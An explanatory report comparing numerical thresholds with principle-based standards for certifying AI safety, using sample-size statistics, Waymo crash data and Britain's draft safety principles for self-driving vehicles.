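# Numerical thresholds and principle-based standards for certifying AI safety in transport, healthcare and finance

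## What does each kind of standard require a company to show?

Safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI) set out what a company must show before, or while, an AI system drives a car, helps to fly an aircraft, reads medical scans or decides on loans. Regulators in transport, healthcare and finance write these standards in two main ways. A numerical threshold is a number, fixed in advance, that a system must meet to pass, such as a maximum crash rate or a minimum share of tumours found. A principle-based standard is a broad statement of what the system or the company must achieve, such as "the vehicle must be safe", and the regulator judges how it applies in each case. Most regulators use some of each. The type of standard determines what evidence a company has to collect, and therefore which dangers that evidence could miss.

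### The vocabulary of approval

Assurance means gathering and checking evidence about a system so that people who did not build it have grounds to trust it. It includes testing, auditing and inspection. Certification is a narrower form of assurance in which a recognised body checks a product, company or person against a stated standard and issues a certificate if they meet it. In early 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government unit, asked experts in aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and other fields about their schemes. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently one of the last parts of the assurance system to mature. This may be because certification needs a standard to exist first.

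Approval regimes also differ in who has to prove what, and when. Under type approval, the European practice for cars, an authority examines a design before sale, usually by testing a sample and reading the maker's documents. The maker may then sell copies of that design. Under self-certification, the American practice for cars, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and starts selling. The regulator later tests cars from the market, investigates defects and can order a recall. A company can therefore face quite different requirements under the same wording in the two places. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, makes this point more generally in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), where he treats the burden of proving compliance as one of several features that make similar-looking rules work differently.

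A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company starts with a claim ("this shuttle is acceptably safe on this route in daylight"), breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A safety management system is the set of procedures and responsibilities a company uses to find and control risks. It concerns the company rather than the product, and outsiders can audit it. Companies often cite their safety management system as part of the evidence in a safety case.

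### Results or conduct, fixed or judged

Most safety standards can be classified by whether they address results (what happens in the world) or conduct (what the company or the driver does), and by whether the authority fixes the pass mark beforehand or judges each case as it comes. These two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations.

*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), the report of a Harvard workshop, gives a railway example of standards for results. A regulator can tell a railway to control the plants beside its track so that they do not "become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", or so that they stay at least three feet away. Either way, the railway decides how to cut them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to regulate the most capable general-purpose AI models, illustrates standards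 for conduct by contrasting a motorway speed limit with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed.

| | Pass mark fixed beforehand | Judged case by case |
|---|---|---|
| **Results** | Plants stay at least three feet from the track | Plants do not become a fire hazard or block the view |
| **Conduct** | Drive no faster than 70 miles per hour | Drive at a reasonable speed |

A standard can therefore be both "outcome-based" and "principle-based", because the first term describes what the standard is about and the second describes how an inspector decides whether a company has met it. The rule about plants that block the view is both, since it names an outcome and gives no number. Official texts often call this kind of wording "outcome-focused", so a standard described that way may well have no numerical target.

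The literature's labels are not much help in working out what a standard requires. In 2018 the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, studied safety rules for high-hazard industries. One chapter of the study, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, observes that professionals use "performance-based" both for a limit on an output, such as sulphur dioxide emissions, and for a duty to run a risk-management programme. Yet a duty to run a programme prescribes actions, however much freedom it leaves over their content. Schuett and colleagues group performance-based, outcome-based, goal-based and management-based regulation under principles because all are less specific than rules, though they acknowledge that some scholars see real differences between them. One of their examples of a principle is the crash test for cars, which fits oddly because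 official crash tests commonly fix the speed, the barrier, the dummy and the highest injury reading the dummy may record.

### One requirement, written four ways

Read literally, a requirement that a driverless car not hit pedestrians sets a target of zero such collisions. No company can prove in advance that its car will meet that target, so a regulator has to turn the requirement into something a company can show.

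If the regulator chooses a crash-rate limit of, say, one injured pedestrian per 20 million miles, it is setting a numerical threshold on an outcome metric, which is a measured result of a system in use. The company submits its mileage logs, its record of every collision, and its calculation of the crash rate, but it does not have to show how the car recognises a pedestrian. The inspector checks that the software, not a human, drove the miles in the calculation, and that those miles fall inside the operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed the car to drive itself. The inspector also checks that no injury is missing, probably by comparing the company's list with police and insurance records.

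This version is hard to apply to a new model because injuries are a lagging metric, which counts harm after it has happened, and the model has no record as a product when its maker applies for approval. Near misses are a leading metric, because they give warning before anyone is hurt. The regulator could let a small fleet onto the road and rely on in-service monitoring, the collection and reporting of safety data after approval, or it could accept a prediction. Some participants in the Harvard workshop warned that performance standards are harder to run when someone has to forecast a rare event than when an agency can measure performance directly, as with a monitor in a smokestack.

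A track test checks the car before customers receive it. The car must stop short of an adult-sized dummy that steps out from behind a parked van, from 40 kilometres per hour, in 19 runs out of 20 (these figures are also invented). The company submits a test report with video and the software version, or hands a car to a laboratory. The inspector checks that the dummy, speed and lighting match the specification and that customers will receive the same software, and then counts the passes. Two inspectors should get the same result. The weakness is that stopping for a dummy is a surrogate measure, used in place of the harm of interest because it is easier to measure. A car that passes could still fail to see a child on a scooter or somebody lying in the road. The link between a surrogate and the harm can be very indirect. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training as a threshold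 for identifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and Schuett and colleagues point out that computation is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are only a proxy for risk.

A broad principle might be that "the vehicle must not expose pedestrians to unreasonable risk". Britain and the UN have chosen similarly broad wording for self-driving vehicles. The company would typically submit a safety case. To support its main claim, it might argue that the car detects pedestrians early enough to stop, slows down where parked vehicles hide the pavement, and pulls over safely if a sensor fails. The evidence could include simulations, track tests and road miles. The company may also set itself a crash-rate target, but it must then defend the choice of target as well as the result. The inspector looks for gaps in the argument, such as a hazard the company never considered or a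 simulation nobody has compared with real traffic. The inspector then judges whether the remaining risk is reasonable, and two competent inspectors could disagree.

Finally, the regulator can require the company to have a management process for finding, controlling and continually reviewing risks to pedestrians. According to the National Academies, the usual requirements of such rules include an internal risk analysis, an evaluation of possible controls, a written plan, training, documentation and sometimes periodic audits. The company submits its hazard log, its procedures for releasing software, its training records and the names of the people responsible. An inspector might pick one near miss from the log and trace who investigated it and whether a correction reached every car. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) associates this approach with situations where firms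 differ too much for a single remedy and where outputs are hard to measure. The inspector does not measure how often the car hits people, so a company with excellent records could pass, at least for a while, even if its car is mediocre.

In the grid above, the principle falls under results judged case by case. The management process falls under conduct and is also mostly judged case by case, although some parts have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether there is a written plan. None of the four versions sets a fixed mark for conduct. A requirement to fit a particular type of sensor would, and the inspector would only have to check that the sensor was there.

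The crash-rate limit and the track test fall into the same cell because both set a target for results, but they require very different evidence. The National Academies also distinguish rules aimed at the ultimate problem from rules aimed at one contributor to it. A crash-rate limit targets the ultimate problem, much like the American fuel-economy rules, which set an average for a maker's whole fleet and leave weight and engine size to the maker. A track test instead targets one contributor, as do the hundreds of federal car standards that separately cover lighting, braking, stability and occupant protection.

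A target for results does not always leave a company free to choose its methods either. Coglianese and colleagues mention nuclear plants, where a required level of safety may come with strict instructions about the computer model used to demonstrate it. In pipelines and offshore oil, the National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* describes American, Canadian, British and Norwegian authorities each combining rules for means with rules for ends, at the level of both the component and the whole problem.

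### When is it cheaper to settle the content in advance?

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the classic economic treatment of this choice, Louis Kaplow of Harvard (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. An authority decides the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas an adjudicator decides the content of a standard afterwards, when judging what somebody did. Kaplow uses "standard" in the American legal sense of a broad command, such as "take reasonable care", which a regulator would call a principle. A numerical threshold is one form of rule.

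Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to do the research first. Standards cost more to use, both for the people who must guess what the law requires of them and for the adjudicator who must decide later. How often the question comes up then settles which is cheaper overall. Write *R* for the cost of creating the rule and *r* for the cost of each use, and *S* and *s* for the same costs under a standard. The rule is cheaper once the number of uses, *n*, satisfies

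*n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose a detailed pedestrian test costs £5 million to develop and £20,000 per application, while a principle costs £500,000 to draft and £200,000 per application in lawyers', engineers' and inspectors' time. The test costs £4.5 million more to develop but saves £180,000 per application, so the two cost the same at 25 applications. The principle is therefore cheaper in a market with three developers, while the test is cheaper if there are hundreds of models a year. But if sensors change so quickly that the regulator has to redesign the test after every ten applications, it never recovers its extra development cost.

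Kaplow also reasons that companies are more likely to act on the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, so a rule may change behaviour more than a standard whose content is decided only after the event. Kaplow separates the question of when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. The common criticism that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct may apply only to simple rules. A speed limit that varied with rain, darkness and school hours would match the danger better than a single number, and drivers could still know it in advance.

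Kaplow's analysis takes it that everybody knows what compliance costs. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, drop that assumption, with bank capital as the illustration. Each bank can hold high or low capital. High capital brings the public a benefit *b* and costs the bank either *c*<sub>L</sub> or *c*<sub>H</sub>, with *c*<sub>L</sub> < *b* < *c*<sub>H</sub>, and only the bank knows which. The regulator must set one requirement for all. If it sets a rule, it has to rely on its prior estimate *p* of the chance that a bank's costs are low, and demanding high capital is worthwhile on average when

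*p* > (*c*<sub>H</sub> − *b*) / (*c*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>L</sub>).

With a benefit of 10 and costs of 4 or 16, that means a chance above one half. If the regulator only tells banks to take due care, it can watch what they do, infer their costs, and set the requirement afterwards. Banks that guessed too low then pay to adjust, and those that guessed too high have wasted money, but the requirement may suit the industry better.

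This works when there are many small banks, none of which can affect the result alone. When adjustment is expensive, a single large bank will deliberately hold low capital, expecting the regulator to be reluctant to order a costly correction. A bank cannot gain from this tactic under a rule. Kotowski and colleagues think most real markets lie somewhere between these extremes. A market with a handful of driverless-car developers seems closer to the single bank. This is a reason to be cautious about principles, and Kaplow's cost comparison does not account for it.

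### Principles and rules for AI

Schuett and colleagues apply the same contrast to AI. They argue that a regulator can write a principle before anyone knows what adequate behaviour looks like, leaving companies, which are more likely to have the expertise, to work it out. Principles usually cover the right cases, need less frequent revision and encourage companies to invent new safety measures. They also let a regulator treat companies differently according to their record. However, principles provide less legal certainty and carry some risk of arbitrary or biased decisions. Compliance is harder to verify, and enforcement often costs more. Because companies interpret the requirement themselves, cautious ones may do too much and bold ones too little, and it can become unclear who is responsible for a failure.

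Rules have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A company knows what it must do and an inspector can check compliance fairly mechanically, but the policymaker has to know in advance what works and keep the rule up to date. Companies may also comply only superficially or look for loopholes. The paper favours starting mainly with principles and adding rules later, though it treats the two as ends of a spectrum and would decide separately how specific each requirement should be.

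This comparison adapts a 2018 research paper for the British government on regulation in general, so it consists mostly of reasoned expectations rather than findings about AI. Evidence on related questions is also thin. Participants in the 2002 Harvard workshop acknowledged that few studies had measured whether performance standards work better than the alternatives, and fifteen years later Coglianese still described the reasons for using them as "largely theoretical and conjectural".

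The rules that Schuett and colleagues have in mind mostly prescribe conduct, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. A numerical threshold on results shares only some of these rules' faults. Like a rule, a crash-rate limit gives certainty and may tempt a company to game it. But it leaves engineers free to innovate, and the regulator can set it without knowing how to build a safe car. The regulator does, however, need a defensible figure for acceptable harm and a reliable way to measure that harm.

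A company may also meet both kinds of standard in a single approval. Schuett and colleagues distinguish legislation, the regulations that agencies issue under it, and voluntary technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The wording normally becomes more specific at each level. An act might require vehicles to be safe, a regulation might require them to detect and avoid pedestrians, and a technical standard might specify the test dummy, the speed and the number of runs. In the EU, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed body gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities presume that it also complies with the law. The company may then be able to show that it meets a broad legal principle with little more than a test score.

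## How much evidence does it take to prove that a numerical threshold is met?

A crash rate that a company submits to a regulator is an estimate. Luck can make a dangerous fleet look safe for a year, or a safe one look dangerous, so the regulator has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. A common choice is 95% confidence, which means the company passes only if a fleet with a true crash rate at or above the limit would produce a record this good no more than 5% of the time. The amount of driving needed depends mostly on how rare the harm is.

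### The rule of three

Suppose the limit is *r* harmful events per mile, and assume that every mile carries the same small risk, independent of every other mile. A fleet exactly at the limit gets through one mile without an event with probability 1 − *r*, and through *n* miles with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is very close to *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup> when *r* is small. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

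*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*.

About 3/*r* miles without an event are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the event rate is below *r* per mile. The rule works for any unit of exposure. Showing this way that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours for the most critical functions would take three billion failure-free hours.

Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to American road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. Crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes 3.9 million miles, or two months for the same fleet.

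These figures are minimums because they assume a perfect record. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would have only about one chance in eleven of driving 275 million miles without a death, so it would usually fail this test.

### Proving a modest improvement

A fairer test allows for some deaths and asks whether the fleet's rate is clearly below the human one. Write *H* for the human rate and *A* for the true improvement, so that *A* = 0.2 means 20% fewer deaths per mile. The formula that Kalra and Paddock use then becomes

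*n* = (1 − *A*)(*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² / (*A*²*H*).

Here *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.842 for 80% power, which means that a fleet with this improvement has an 80% chance of passing the test.

Proving a 20% improvement would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer fleet about 99, and it takes numbers of that size to tell the two apart reliably. Because the formula squares *A*, smaller improvements quickly become impractical to prove. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

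Large improvements are much easier to prove. A fleet that cuts deaths by 80% would need to drive roughly 580 million miles, according to an exact calculation (the formula is unreliable when it predicts only a handful of deaths). A regulator that wants proof before approval can therefore get it for a large improvement in a common harm, but not for a slight improvement in a rare one.

### The same calculation for a diagnostic test

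Diagnostic tests make mistakes far more often than cars kill people, so their thresholds need much less evidence. Take an AI system that looks for cancer in scans, and suppose the regulator requires a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the system finds) above 85%. If the system missed nobody, 23 diseased patients would be enough to show this with 97.5% confidence. But a system with a true sensitivity of 90% would find all 23 only 9% of the time, so its developer needs a larger trial that leaves room for misses. With *p*<sub>0</sub> as the threshold and *p*<sub>1</sub> as the true sensitivity, the number of diseased patients is

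*n* = [*z*<sub>α</sub>√(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + *z*<sub>β</sub>√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)².

For 97.5% one-sided confidence, *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.96. With 80% power, the formula gives about 360 patients, and the system must find roughly 89% of them.

All of these patients must have the disease. The developer has to recruit about 3,600 people if one in ten of those tested has it, and about 36,000 if one in a hundred does. A developer can avoid recruiting so many people by selecting archived scans that show cancer, but the sample then doesn't resemble the patients a clinic sees.

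### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless robotaxis in several American cities, has now driven far enough to try these calculations on a real fleet. A federal order requires American operators to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's researchers divide the number of crashes the company has reported by its mileage, then compare that rate with the rate of police-reported crashes for human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties. The comparison excludes freeways.

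Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles with human benchmarks for eleven types of crash. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, cites their estimate of 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Human drivers would have had roughly a dozen such crashes over that distance, so the estimate must rest on about two Waymo crashes. With so few crashes, the margin of error runs from a reduction of around 40% to one of almost 100%.

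The newest figures are much firmer. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. It also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% lower, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% lower and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

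Waymo also worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. Swiss Re supplied the human baseline, which Human Progress says covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims that were still open. Human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance. Insurance claims avoid the gaps in police records, but liability claims mostly concern crashes for which the insured driver may be to blame, so they measure only part of the harm on the road.

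The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 by hand and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

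The intervals below allow for chance in Waymo's counts and treat the human figures as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow.

| Study | Harm | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, 25.3 million miles | Property-damage claims | 9 | 78 | 88% (78–95%) |
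| Swiss Re and Waymo, 25.3 million miles | Bodily-injury claims | 2 | 26 | 92% (72–99%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Police-reportable crashes | 64 | about 200 | 68% (60–76%) |

Outsiders can check the crash counts in these studies fairly well, because NHTSA publishes the reports and can investigate a company that leaves crashes out. But all of the studies rely on Waymo for the mileage, which it discloses voluntarily. Even so, the differences are too large for chance to plausibly explain, so any serious doubt has to be about whether the comparison is fair.

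### Which human driver?

NHTSA estimates that human drivers don't report about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas a robotaxi company has to report even minor ones. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes to include the missing 32%. Without this correction, its 82% reduction would shrink to about 74%, which would still make it much safer than human drivers. The correction could reverse the result for a fleet closer to the human rate. A fleet that looked 20% safer with it would look about 18% more dangerous without it. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are.

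The unit of counting matters just as much. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi fleet counts every one of its vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make the fleet look over 70% worse than it is.

The comparison also depends on which drivers the benchmark includes. Waymo's covers all drivers in an area, including the drunk, the tired and the distracted. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. British law requires the safety of a "careful and competent" driver, which is a higher standard than the average, so a crash rate compared with the average does not show whether a fleet meets it. The Swiss Re study did make one tougher comparison, with cars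 from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions barely changed, at 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.

The benchmark can also change when human driving does. During the pandemic the American death rate rose from 1.11 to 1.37 per 100 million miles, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) links to speeding, drunk driving and unworn seat belts. The zero-death test would then have required about 219 million miles instead of 270 million, without any improvement in the cars. A regulator can avoid this by fixing the benchmark in advance, but then has to decide when to update it.

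Finally, some roads are easier than others. By Waymo's figures, the human rate for injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a company could improve its average by moving cars to Phoenix. Waymo adjusts for this by weighting the human rate according to where its cars drive. This may partly explain why its San Francisco results look so much better than those of IIHS, which used regional mileage, although the two also count different kinds of crash. Weighting by place cannot account for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. It also cannot show how safe the cars would be on roads they never use. The comparison covers no freeways and hardly any snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' criticism that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

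### When the software changes

The rule of three assumes a constant risk, but a software update can change the risk in every car overnight. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, examines this problem from the position of an insurer setting a premium. The paper treats each release as a new risk that shares some features with the old one. It uses credibility theory, in which actuaries give a group's own record a weight between 0 and 1 and take the rest of the estimate from a wider average. With 648 Waymo crashes and about 116 million miles, the weights for individual cities were between 0.12 and 0.46, so even the best-documented city's own record supplied less than half of its estimate. There are even fewer data for a single software version in a single city.

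Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that splitting them would weaken the statistics and that most of the miles are recent. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it does not show that the latest version is safe. Waymo relies on a safety case and on tests before each release to show that.

The problem is worse for rarer harms. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, one version would have to run unchanged for about 16 months to pass the zero-death test. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles in these cities, so a version with no such crash could pass the equivalent test after 14 million miles, which would take less than four weeks. For injuries of any severity, collecting enough data would take only days. A regulator could therefore reasonably require fresh evidence on injuries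 after each major update, but not on deaths.

### Which harms the mileage can settle

Waymo has driven enough miles to show that its service causes far fewer injury crashes than the average local driver on surface streets in these cities. The same goes for serious injuries, airbag deployments, and injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. The British government rightly adds that these findings cover only one operator.

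Even with this much data, whether a system meets a numerical threshold can depend on the confidence level, so the regulator has to set both. Waymo has had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, about one per 39 million miles, which is roughly half the invented limit of one injured pedestrian per 20 million miles. With 95% one-sided confidence, the true rate could be as high as one per 20.6 million miles, and Waymo just passes. With 97.5% confidence, it could be as high as one per 18.8 million, and Waymo fails.

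Whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths remains unsettled. Even a record of no deaths over 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that the zero-death test requires at the national rate. Waymo says it has too few miles for a result, and it does not report deaths separately. If its cars do cut deaths by 80%, Waymo would probably need about 580 million miles to prove it, a total it would reach in about a year and a half at its mid-2026 pace. The national rate is only a rough guide to city streets, so the number of miles needed could be quite different.

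In the meantime, developers have to use indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Their software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and that a tool then estimate the system's failure rate from thousands of slightly altered inputs. This is much faster than driving, since a computer can generate as many inputs as the statistics require. But the result holds only for the kinds of alteration sampled, which may leave out some of the worst road hazards because nobody thought of them. Both methods measure a surrogate for deaths, and someone still has to show that the surrogate predicts them.

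No other American robotaxi operator has published comparable data. Companies must report their crashes but not their miles, so IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, although it identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox. An earlier comparison suggests that Waymo's results are a poor guide to its rivals' safety. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used mileage reported to California regulators and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed far more often in San Francisco than human ride-hail drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often.

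Tesla does publish mileage, and reports about 5.1 million miles per major collision, compared with 0.7 million for an American benchmark. But a human supervises the cars, so the figures measure the driver and the software together. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) also notes that such company disclosures generally use average drivers as the benchmark rather than matched vehicles. To work around the missing mileage, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all American operators. This can show that a fleet has an unusual share of one kind of crash, but not how often it crashes.

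## Why have Britain and the UN set no crash-rate target for self-driving vehicles?

Britain and the UN both judge self-driving vehicles by comparison with a good human driver, and neither has set a maximum rate of crashes, injuries or deaths. The British government considered such a limit in 2026 and published its reasons for leaving it out. Existing crash data help show how strong those reasons are.

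### Britain's route to the road

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs both type approval and a separate authorisation before it can drive itself on public roads. Type approval covers the vehicle's technical safety and will apply the new UN regulation on automated driving. According to the UK government's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework*, the Vehicle Certification Agency, which already grants type approvals, will also handle authorisation.

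Authorisation depends on a legal test called the "self-driving test". A vehicle passes if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously by means of some feature, and if it can do so safely and legally. To clarify what "safely" means, the Act requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles and to have "particular regard" to it when applying the test. This wording seems to let the Secretary of State weigh the principles together, so a vehicle may not need to pass each one separately.

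After authorisation, the authorities can still demand safety data and impose sanctions, and independent inspectors can investigate incidents. The Secretary of State must also publish an annual assessment of the whole self-driving fleet, including how far its performance fits the principles.

The Act gives the principles two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer. The wording goes back to a 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official law-reform bodies. The Commissions consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers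 in general, but they agreed on little else. The Commissions left the choice to ministers and recommended publishing a standard against which safety could be measured.

The draft statement of June 2026 sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. The UK government argues that this is a higher standard than the average driver meets. It decided against going higher partly because nobody had defined a higher standard, and partly because British requirements stricter than the UN's could delay vehicles that might save lives.

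These principles are still in draft. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and according to the UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), ministers will ask Parliament to approve the final statement in 2027. The government expects the rest of the framework to be in place in the second half of that year.

### The ten draft principles

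Under the draft, self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide to using British roads
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety in Great Britain for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
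8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory where they will operate

Most of these describe behaviour that a passenger could observe. The sixth specifies a result, and the explanatory text adds that vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, which no test drive could show.

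The tenth principle also restricts the statistics a company can use. Any data on human drivers should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. A company that relies on American crash figures will have to explain why they apply to Britain. It will also struggle, as Waymo has, to find a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers.

### Testing the reasons against a target

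A respondent to the government's 2025 call for evidence and a participant in its public workshops both suggested a numerical standard, such as requiring self-driving vehicles to have x% fewer collisions than human drivers or to match the safest y% of them. The government replied that there would be too little data, that a sound benchmark would be hard to set, and that the results would arrive too late for the authorisation decision.

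The shortage of data is a serious problem for some harms but not for others. A hypothetical British pilot has 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year and actually cut crashes by 80%. The table shows how far they would have to drive for an 80% chance of proving an improvement with 95% confidence. It uses human crash rates from Waymo's American cities and assumes that the software's risk stays constant.

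| Harm | To prove fewer crashes than human drivers | To prove at least 50% fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.7 million miles (4 months) | 6.3 million miles (15 months) |
| Serious injury or death | 29 million miles (6 years) | 111 million miles (22 years) |

A target of "x% fewer" takes much more driving to prove than an improvement of any size, because the company has to rule out every improvement smaller than x. British roads are also safer than American ones, so the distances needed in Britain would probably be longer. The government is therefore right that small pilots cannot settle the question for serious injuries in the "short-medium term". For injuries of any severity, a commercial service with several hundred cars could probably settle it within a few years.

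The government points out different problems with the benchmark: risk varies between types of road, data for individual localities may be insufficient, and official statistics miss some collisions. Some police forces have also had trouble collecting data, which makes local comparisons unreliable. However, a regulator could weight the human crash rate by place, as Waymo does, and fix a correction for unreported crashes in advance. The government trusts its national figures enough to set a target for human and automated driving together. Its road safety strategy aims to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035, from a 2022–2024 baseline. A benchmark for serious harm looks feasible nationally, even if not for a few districts of a single city.

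Britain will still need some benchmark, because the annual assessment has to address whether self-driving vehicles are as safe as careful and competent drivers and whether they have made the roads safer. Ministers cannot answer either question without estimating how many crashes human drivers would have had. The government has postponed this problem until the vehicles are on the road by not setting a number.

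The government's best argument against a target is that collisions can be counted only once a system is in use, so the Secretary of State will not know a new system's British crash rate when deciding whether to authorise it. This justifies keeping a target out of the self-driving test, but it does not prevent the government from setting one for the annual assessment, or for a company that wants to expand from a pilot to a full service. Some respondents to the call for evidence made a similar proposal, to judge the quality of the engineering before deployment and compare crash rates with those of human drivers as the data accumulate.

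A single crash rate can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers would injure 90 car occupants and 10 cyclists on some set of roads, while a self-driving fleet would injure 40 and 20. Total injuries fall by 40%, but injuries to cyclists double. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that a decision about whether a vehicle is safe enough should cover legal and ethical questions as well as the overall balance of risk. The sixth draft principle reflects a similar concern. A regulator could also address this concern by setting separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and other groups, although each limit would need its own data.

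### From good behaviour to fewer crashes

Instead of setting a target, the government reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as those drivers and the roads will become safer. This treats good behaviour as a surrogate measure of safety, but the consultation offers little direct evidence that it predicts crash rates.

Evidence from human drivers gives some reason for caution about relying on a driving test, because a pass leaves a good deal of risk undetected. New drivers have all shown an examiner that they can control a car, spot hazards and obey the rules. Yet respondents to the call for evidence noted that 20% of collisions involve a driver aged 17 to 24, and cited a government study, Cohort 2, which found that new drivers became significantly safer in the months after passing their test. The comparison with software is imperfect,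 because young people may drive carefully for the examiner and then recklessly to impress their friends, whereas software has no such motive. But software can fail in situations that a human learner would handle easily, and a short drive may not include any of them.

One advantage of the behavioural approach is that people understand it. In six public workshops commissioned by the government, participants readily described "careful and competent" driving as a set of behaviours and seldom in terms of statistics or outcomes. They found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, and accepted it more readily once they knew it meant better than the average driver.

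### What respondents wanted

The call for evidence drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. The organisations included 11 safety and road-user groups, nine insurers and seven vehicle makers or technology developers, but no universities or disability groups. The UK government's summary rarely gives the number of respondents on each side, so it is a better guide to the arguments than to how much support each had.

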